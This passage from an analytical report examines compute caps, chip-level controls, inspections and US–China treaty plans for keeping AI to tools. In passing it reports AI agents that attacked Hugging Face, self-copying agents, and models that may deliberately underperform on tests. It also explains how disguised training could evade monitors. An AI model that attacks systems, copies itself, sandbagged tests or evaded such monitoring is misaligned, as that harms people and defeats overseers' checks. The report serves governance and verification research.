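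- **Discarded trials.** A company trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and its staff keep the best. Only 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP count, although the company spent 9 × 10²⁷.

The exemption for discarded trials leaves a gap. A company could use many times the capped amount of computing power to find a good model, as long as each trial stayed below the cap and people chose which model to keep. If software made that choice, the discarded trials would apparently count toward the cap, because their results affected which model was kept.

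In other cases the rule may count too much. Web pages now contain a lot of text written by chatbots, and the computation used to train all of those chatbots could count toward the total for any model trained on those pages. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. Read literally, the rule would add the computation used to train Claude to the total for its successor, and that total to the next model's. A company could eventually reach the cap without making its training runs larger. Regulators would probably need to ignore contributions below some minimum size.

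MIRI's treaty mostly avoids this problem by counting only the computing power used to adjust a model's weights. But it then seems to leave out the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled.

Aguirre's speed cap also counts only computation that could have affected an output. Based on the earlier figure for GPT-4, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would let about 25,000 copies produce text at the speed of human thought. Separate ChatGPT conversations wouldn't count as one system because they don't affect one another, but the OpenAI agents that coordinated the Hugging Face attack presumably would. A limit on groups of cooperating agents addresses a real danger, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to know which agents were communicating.

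### How quickly a cap loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, regulators have to divide a cap by rᵗ after t years to keep blocking the same capability. After two years, a 10²⁷ FLOP cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ if r is 3, or to 2.8 × 10²⁵ if r is 6, which is not much more than was used to train GPT-4.

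It is hard to estimate r because developers have improved their methods and used more computation at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give a factor of about 6. But k comes from only three generations of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

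Newer estimates haven't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Its main source measures the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so it is more relevant to a speed cap than to a training cap.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, about 60× per year. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. This may be the best measure for a cap, because regulators want to know how soon another developer could reproduce a forbidden capability with a smaller training run. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for the levels.

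| Source of estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |

If the catch-up estimate is right, developers could bring a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take about six years. MIRI therefore wants to restrict both computing power and research into better algorithms.

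Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule of yearly reductions could not account for such a jump. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council on which the United States and China both have vetoes approved it.

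Lowering Aguirre's cap could also force a company to switch off a model that was legal when the company trained it, because the cap applies to a model's outputs. Lawmakers could exempt older models, but this would favor the companies that had trained the largest ones before the change.

A compute cap would also restrict developers unequally, because some use compute much more efficiently than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one company could achieve under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit what another would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do.

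*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this makes a given capability about 15 times cheaper after two years, so inspectors would have to watch many more potential developers.

A strict cap might, however, slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were much smaller for small models. A study described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate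 the biggest past advances. If that remains true, a ban on large experiments would prevent some discoveries. But Aguirre's cap would allow experiments much larger than GPT-4's training run, so this effect would mainly help a cap as low as MIRI's.

### What the count leaves out

A cap on training compute would not separate tools from agents, even if regulators measured computation perfectly and updated the cap every year. A model's training compute is the same whether a company sells it as an adviser or connects it to a scaffold and lets it work unattended overnight.

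Aguirre's cap would forbid a weather agency from training a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even though the model would only predict the weather. The Llama and Qwen models used in the self-copying agents that Pan and colleagues tested were each trained with less than 1% of the computation the cap allows, by the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. MIRI's limit would have stopped both models, along with many harmless ones.

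Exceptions could help the weather agency. MIRI's technical body could authorize larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Governments could also set lower thresholds for dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. But each exception requires someone to judge what a model is for, which a simple count of operations was supposed to make unnecessary.

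Aguirre calls his caps a blunt instrument that probably won't prevent a dangerous AGI unless they are quite low. His plan doesn't depend on them alone, so the objection is more serious for a program that relies mainly on a cap.

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning for longer when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The EU's threshold doesn't count computation at run time, but Aguirre's total cap does. Under that cap, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use at most another 10²⁶ on a single answer, which would take nearly 12 days at the speed cap.

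MIRI's treaty has no separate limit on reasoning at run time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that governments might have to monitor such reasoning if it became dangerous, but points out that it may require large clusters that inspectors already watch. Aguirre's estimates for o3 partly support this, since 16 H100s would need between 18 hours and a week for each ARC-AGI puzzle. But the need for large clusters is shrinking. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a fixed speed cap would become less restrictive.

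In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds more broadly. In Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds overlook how people use a model. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended thresholds as an initial filter for finding models that deserve closer attention.

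Later work has mostly supported this limited role. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that thresholds are useful mainly as an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Ansari wants rules for computation at run time but also considers training compute useful for a first screening.

A cap needs a stronger justification than a filter, because a filter that catches a harmless model only requires its developer to do extra tests, whereas a cap would prevent the developer from building it. Aguirre's reporting threshold can work as a filter, but his ban and MIRI's need the further argument that testing a finished model may come too late. Barnett argues that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that once it exists, a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has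 deleted every copy. If he is right, a cap may be justified even though it blocks some harmless models. But if companies can safely test a dangerous model and keep its weights secure, a filter would provide much of the same protection while still letting developers build harmless models.

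## Checking that developers build only tools

Caps and filters both depend on knowing what developers did with their chips. Under a tool-only rule, inspectors have to find out how much computation a developer used and what the developer made with it. With present methods, they can measure the computation far better than they can identify what it produced. Thousands of chips running for months leave traces in shipping records, electricity use and network traffic. But the difference between a protein model and an agent lies mostly in code, data and weights, which companies guard closely.

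Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

- Did the declared training or use of AI happen as declared?
- Does it comply with the rules?
- Are known data centers doing anything undeclared?
- Are there hidden data centers?

The difference between tools and agents matters most for the second check, but much of the technical work concerns the other three. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data center, so that a company can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper deliberately does not address which work a law should allow or whether the declared work complies.

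### Controls built into chips

Aguirre wants to build some of the enforcement into the chips, and describes five controls. The controls rely on a secret number inside each chip, called a private key. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check which chip signed them.

The first control checks where a chip is. A station sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the station, and using several stations can narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it in a machine near the station. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes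 theft of the key as the main security problem. In December 2025 Nvidia described location software for its chips, but customers choose whether to install it, and a version that owners can't refuse is still only a proposal.

A chip could also store a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. This would limit the size of a training run, because chips that train a large model together must constantly share results. A variant in *Mechanisms to Verify* limits the speed of connections instead. A group of 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves, but their link to the outside would be fast enough only for text, not for the weight adjustments that chips exchange during training. The paper suggests that this needs only minor changes to existing technology, but so far it is only a design. The speed limit also wouldn't do much to restrict agents, since they can work together by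 exchanging text.

Under a metered license, a chip performs a set amount of work and then stops until it receives a new signed permission. Several governments could hold keys, so that none could switch the chips on or off alone. Intel and IBM already sell server features that they unlock remotely, but metered licenses for AI chips exist only as proposals.

Speed limits, which would stop a model from running faster than a set rate, are also only a proposal for AI. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and miners defeated it on others within about a year.

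The fifth control, signed proof of training, comes closest to showing what a developer made. The chip's system software records which code and data a training run loaded and how much computation it used, then signs the record together with a fingerprint of the finished weights. Baker and colleagues cite a limited open-source prototype. A company could still leave out a record that counted against it unless the chip made complete records and nobody could turn the feature off. Somebody would also have to judge whether the recorded code and data were for a tool or an agent.

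Aguirre thinks that current chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme, and that such security features have generally worked well in phones and laptops. Baker and colleagues are much less confident. They point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and that Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chips, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

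Both views may be right, but about different opponents. A company that could lose its license has good reason not to tamper with its chips, so imperfect controls could help enforce a domestic law. But a government secretly breaking a treaty could have a laboratory take the chips apart.

### Inspectors, meters and staff

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. A registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory until someone destroys the chip, and inspectors would check random samples. *Mechanisms to Verify* favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because few factories make the chips and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia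 would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do what researchers call compute accounting. The company declares what each group of chips did and for how long. Inspectors rerun random segments of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results roughly match. They also add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. If a large share of the chips' time is unaccounted for, the company has to explain it.

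Power meters offer another check. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. On AI models it hadn't seen, their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because the chip's power use briefly dips each time it updates the model's weights.

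*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in detecting training across nine types of chip, using the chips' built-in readings, which add almost no overhead. The method wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training, so checking 10,000 chips that were only running models might produce around 300 false alarms. An owner who controls the software could also fake the readings, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp prefer a probe that belongs to the inspector.

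Disguised training is harder to catch. In the most difficult cases, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp then raised their rate to at least 98% by adding a rule. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even imperfect monitoring can substantially slow developers who cheat.

A company's own staff may be the best source on what it is making. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see what their employer has declared, so they can spot false claims. Inspectors would meet staff regularly in person, and a program could offer staff anonymity and rewards. Inconsistent answers in interviews could also reveal violations. To protect trade secrets, both sides could agree on a narrow list of questions.

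How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4. If that many people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94% (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). With 20 people, it would be only about 18%, and a company would probably choose its 20 most loyal employees. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI does more of the research, which is already happening at Anthropic.

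*Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that governments could start inspections immediately, given access, and set up interviews and whistleblower programs within a year. It also estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, but that most other methods would need years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centers, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data center that both sides trust for confidential checks.

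Serious work on these checks may have barely begun. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on monitoring devices that attach to chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware controls more generally.

### Signs that a training run is making an agent

Both power-meter studies distinguished training from other work, but neither tried to identify the kind of model being trained. Baker and colleagues say that such measurements are too coarse to enforce a ban on one type of development. Inspectors would need to look at the training itself to tell an agent from a tool.

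Developers train models to work as agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which software scores many attempts at a task and training makes the successful behavior more likely. A coding agent's tasks may take hundreds of steps inside simulated computers with files, web browsers and command lines. Several features of such a training run could make an inspector suspicious, though each also has a lawful explanation.

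| Feature of the run | Why it suggests an agent | Lawful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It starts from a general language model | The model supplies the generality | The company is making an assistant that only answers questions |
| It rewards success on tasks with many steps | The model learns to work without help | The system learns one narrow task, such as a board game |
| It uses simulated computers | The model practices taking actions | The company is making a narrow tool for testing software |

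All three together would be strong evidence. An inspector could also test copies of the model saved during training, by putting them in a good scaffold and measuring how long a task they can complete. This would catch an agent whose training raised no suspicion, but it has the same problems as any capability test, including that models may deliberately underperform.

The simulated tasks and the software that scores them are valuable trade secrets, so companies won't want inspectors to copy them. One solution is confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program without either being able to copy the other's data. The company supplies its encrypted code, data and weights, the inspector supplies the tests, and the program outputs only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the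 non-profit OpenMined. If the two sides don't trust the chip, they can use a separate computer cluster. The inspector secures the machines, and the company controls what information leaves the building.

A short result protects secrets but gives the inspector little information about a borderline case. The program could look for simulated computers in the training code, but someone would have to decide in advance how many steps make a task too long. If the result is "fail", the company will want to know why, and settling the dispute may require showing inspectors more secret material. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is an unsolved problem. Inspectors therefore couldn't yet rely on this method to catch a dishonest company, although it could let them check an honest one without seeing much of its secret material.

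### A protein cluster that might be training an agent

Suppose a drug company declares that it will use 2,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a protein model, but inspectors suspect the company is training an agent.

Inspectors first count the chips. At half their top speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. This is nearly twice what DeepSeek-R1 required, so the company could easily train a capable language model. But the total doesn't prove that it is training one. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company might be training a larger protein model.

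A power meter that detects training doesn't help, since the company has already said it is training a model. A better method is to record the power use of the declared work and look for departures from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on one H200 chip with a small model. The declared work was running the model or sitting idle, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

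These results are impressive, but the drug company's case is harder because both the declared work and the suspected work are training. Many protein models are transformers, like language models, so their power use may be similar. Kimpson didn't test whether the monitor could distinguish two such models. Reinforcement learning might make the agent's training detectable, since the chips would spend much of their time generating attempts and exchanging data with the simulated computers.

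False alarms are another difficulty at scale. Kimpson's monitor gave one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 2,000 chips would produce about 5,500 a day, although inspectors could ignore any that didn't appear on many chips at once. The monitor also learns what to accept from a recording of the declared work. If the company secretly trains an agent while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can learn to accept that training too, and then miss it without raising an alarm on declared work.

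*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found the opposite error, in which other work is mistaken for training. Five kinds of work that didn't train a model had the power pattern of training, and every detection rule labeled them as training at least 97% of the time. A power reading can therefore justify a closer look, but it is poor evidence of whether a developer broke the rules.

The most informative step is to rerun random segments of the declared training. If the results match the declared ones and the data consists of amino-acid sequences, inspectors can be fairly confident that this part of the work is producing a protein model. A confidential test of the finished weights could confirm that the model predicts proteins and can't follow instructions or operate a computer.

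The company could train an agent in the time it can't account for by downloading DeepSeek-R1 and training it further. If this took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the computation originally used to train R1, the cluster could finish in less than five days, or about 5% of the declared period. Chip failures or record-keeping errors could plausibly explain a gap of that size. MIRI's treaty would forbid this much further training of an existing model, but that wouldn't make the training easier to detect.

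The inspectors could probably rule out that most of the cluster was training an agent, but not a small side project. Interviews would help, because building simulated computers requires skills that have little to do with proteins. Inspectors could ask who does that work and why a drug company hired them.

### Use inside companies

A company may also build a lawful question-answering model and use it as an agent in its own offices. This requires only a scaffold, so there may be no suspicious training to find. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products miss internal uses, including unsafe research. Two of the most important examples in 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and Claude's work on Anthropic's own AI research, were internal.

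Chip monitoring is a weak way to check that developers build only tools. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, monitoring would begin by determining whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. An agent that runs on an existing model would look like permitted use. This approach is reasonable for a treaty about superintelligence, but a tool-only rule would need more than chip monitoring.

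Inspectors would need logs of what the company's models did, including the commands they ran, the permissions they had and when a person approved an action. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely, so that every copy would run where inspectors could check it. Inspectors could sample the logs through confidential computing. They could also check for missing logs by comparing the computation the logs account for with the computation the chips performed.

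Widespread internal use would be difficult to hide even without these systems. If thousands of employees rely on agents every day, any of them could tell an inspector. Use by a small team would be much harder to detect. Baker and colleagues think that power sensors could miss a small deployment because its computation would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that too few people would know about it for interviews and whistleblowing to be reliable. Controls inside chips and close monitoring of network traffic might eventually detect it, but both still need a lot of research.

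Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and that methods that track AI chips would miss training spread across thousands of consumer devices. These gaps will grow as better algorithms and cheaper chips make violations easier. They conclude that governments probably can't prevent any particular capability indefinitely. Verification could still give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

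## International plans in stages, and how long a ban would last

Inspections can only gain time, and governments would have to agree on how to use it. ControlAI, MIRI, Aguirre and the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, have each set out steps for doing so. All four plans eventually need both the United States and China, but they differ on who should move first and how long to wait for superintelligence.

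### National bans first

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, called Safety, consists of the national bans and the licensing of large training runs. ControlAI expects these measures to hold for 20 years, but the bans wouldn't automatically expire after that.

Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because national laws could collapse if countries compete or if someone builds superintelligence in secret. An International AI Safety Commission would set limits on computing power, tighten them as algorithms improve, and monitor compliance. An International AI Tribunal would judge disputes. A joint laboratory called GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do the research too dangerous to leave to competing companies, and member countries would share the benefits.

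One reader in the online discussion of the plan compared GUARD to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that companies might accept it more readily if it sold shares and access to its models. But a laboratory that depended on sales would have the same reason as any company to make its models stronger.

Phase 2, Flourishing, would begin once the international system is stable. Scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and to engineer AI that is safe by design, then build transformative AI under human control.

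With the phases in this order, the first countries to pass the bans would give up powerful AI before any international body could restrain their rivals. *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, a project from a June 2025 event held to find flaws in the plan, points out that Phase 0 gives countries little incentive to join. GUARD's shared benefits would give them a reason to join, but only in Phase 1.

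### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with the two most important countries, the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Other countries could join the treaty without a seat on the council.

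Members would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Large data centers could stay where they are, with the same owners, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. One possible schedule would give countries 10 days to declare and centralize sites with more than 100,000 H100s, and another 30 days for sites with more than 10,000. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find a site with about 10,000 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

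The treaty also accounts for the risk that members might leave. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, since chips last only a few years. Chip-making equipment could keep supplying a country with chips for much longer after it withdrew, so each sale of equipment would need the council's consensus. The council could also limit yearly chip production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving.

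The limits on research are the most controversial part. They cover research on better ways to train general models, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted, so Google DeepMind could keep improving AlphaFold unless its new methods also made general models much stronger.

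MIRI considers this enforceable because few people do the most important work. It estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. This should work fairly well against large teams, which need many people and chips. MIRI acknowledges that it is much weaker against a few people with a new approach and ordinary computers.

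American courts might also object on free-speech grounds. They have never settled whether the government can treat privately developed knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone discovers it. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

If a member suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets a challenge inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's treaty, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would get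 legal protection and offers of asylum.

### Starting with a pause, or slowing down

Aguirre's plan starts with an American pause, in which the White House would ask companies to stop any training run above his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would warn other countries that the pause might end if they didn't do the same. Within about a year, the United States would add registration and controls on chips. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and any other country that makes advanced chips. The treaty would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips would eventually send usage data directly to the agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

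The first step needs no foreign agreement and is easy to reverse, but it wouldn't give diplomats much time. MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By comparison, the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. MIRI estimated that even an agreement between the United States and China would probably hold for only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

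*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario that its authors recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries move toward superintelligence slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's authors, wants companies to be transparent about everything except their model weights.

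Under the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each side would audit the other's chips, and 98.5% of chips would be in audited sites. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would equal 300,000. If those chips were in one place and ran at half their top speed, they would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. But many different owners would probably hold them, so the unaudited chips would help small secret projects more than a single giant one.

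This plan is much more permissive than a tool-only rule. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, so machines would do most jobs well before superintelligence arrived. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

### Why the United States and China might join

Like Aguirre, MIRI argues that neither power could gain by building superintelligence first. It admits that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop, but expects this to change once leaders understand the danger. Members could also buy and use AI chips, which they would try to keep from everyone else.

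Under the treaty, the United States would lose its lead in AI, as MIRI concedes. Chinese chip manufacturers would stay permanently behind those that supply Nvidia, because the treaty restricts research into making better chips. China might accept this if it could buy American chips freely, but it would then depend on a rival that could stop selling them. MIRI's case is strong only if both governments think losing control is more likely than winning the race, and President Trump's promise to "only encourage superintelligence" suggests that his government does not think so.

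So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Beijing later said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A ban would need a shared definition of superintelligence, which will be harder to write while one government uses the word for all AI.

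In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still setting up the incident channel. None of the measures he described, as Sputnik reported them, would limit what either country may build.

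Even the incident channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. MIRI also has a staged version of its treaty, which starts with confidence-building and transparency. The channel would fit that first stage, but the two governments have shown little interest in the later ones.

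### Countries that refuse

Under MIRI's treaty, members would try to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside it. If a country outside the treaty still worked toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centers. The treaty calls these "protective actions". They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members couldn't use them to annex territory or overthrow a government.

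This is more dangerous than it sounds, partly because a member could act alone, without a council vote, on what it considered credible evidence. The treaty also treats unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members could consider a country outside the treaty a lawful target if it trained a model like gpt-oss-120B, which is far from superintelligent.

MIRI bases these actions on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it ever allows a country to strike first. A training run would be a difficult case. If the country that refused had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centers might start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

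In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter countries from seeking a decisive advantage in AI, even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a country that feared a rival was about to gain such an advantage would sabotage the rival's AI project, for example by hacking it. Since each side would know this, neither would try for the advantage. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, and are not calling for attacks.

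*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, because it would slow both sides. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, and warns that the threats could lead to war. If companies made their systems very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

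Deterrence also depends on knowing what to respond to. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, but inspectors would struggle to tell an agent from a protein model even with access to the data center, and a foreign spy would usually know less. A country might attack a harmless project, miss a dangerous one, or mistake an accident for sabotage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for a government, but if they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, China might have suspected the United States. The incident channel would be very useful then, even if the two countries never agree on a ban.

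*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes combining deterrence with an international organization that would keep most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure sites. The organization could deny dangerous projects access to that computing power, and countries would intervene by themselves only in extreme cases. This would leave fewer sites that anyone might need to attack, but countries would have to hand over their chips first.

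### How a ban would end

The plans give four different answers: a fixed term, release on conditions, a permanent ban, and Aguirre's "at least for a while".

| Plan | When superintelligence would be allowed | What people would do with the time |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | After at least 20 years, once people can control it | Build international institutions, then a science of intelligence and safe engineering |
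| AI Futures Project | Around 2040 | Solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and spread control of AI widely |
| MIRI | When governments agree that its conditions are met | Alignment research, and preparation for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Never | Write safety rules for other advanced AI |
| Aguirre | Not "at least for a while", and only with strong guarantees of safety | Develop tool AI and ways to prove that systems are safe |

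A fixed term is easy to understand, and governments may accept a sacrifice more readily if they know when it ends. But reaching that date wouldn't show that AI had become safe. If nobody had solved alignment by 2040, governments would have to choose between extending the delay and going ahead, and companies that had spent years preparing for 2040 would press them to go ahead.

MIRI's possible conditions for lifting a ban are more detailed than the two in the Statement on Superintelligence. Researchers would need years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Somebody would still have to decide when these conditions are met. Under MIRI's treaty that would presumably be the council, where either the United States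 or China alone could keep the ban in place. A conditional ban could therefore formally last forever, and a country tired of waiting would be more likely to withdraw.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a looser treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight and pause it if auditors found the risks unacceptable. This avoids having to lift a ban later, but it relies on auditors finding the danger in time.

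Ending a ban could be dangerous in itself, because chips and ideas would keep accumulating while it was in force. Suppose a ban held AI's abilities constant for ten years. If chips continued to provide 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, the same money would buy about 14 times as much at the end. If the ban halved the yearly improvement in algorithms from its usual factor of 3 to 1.5, algorithms would become about 58 times as efficient over the same period. On the day the ban ended, a developer with the same budget could train a model with the equivalent of about 800 times as much computation, and progress that would have taken years could happen in months.

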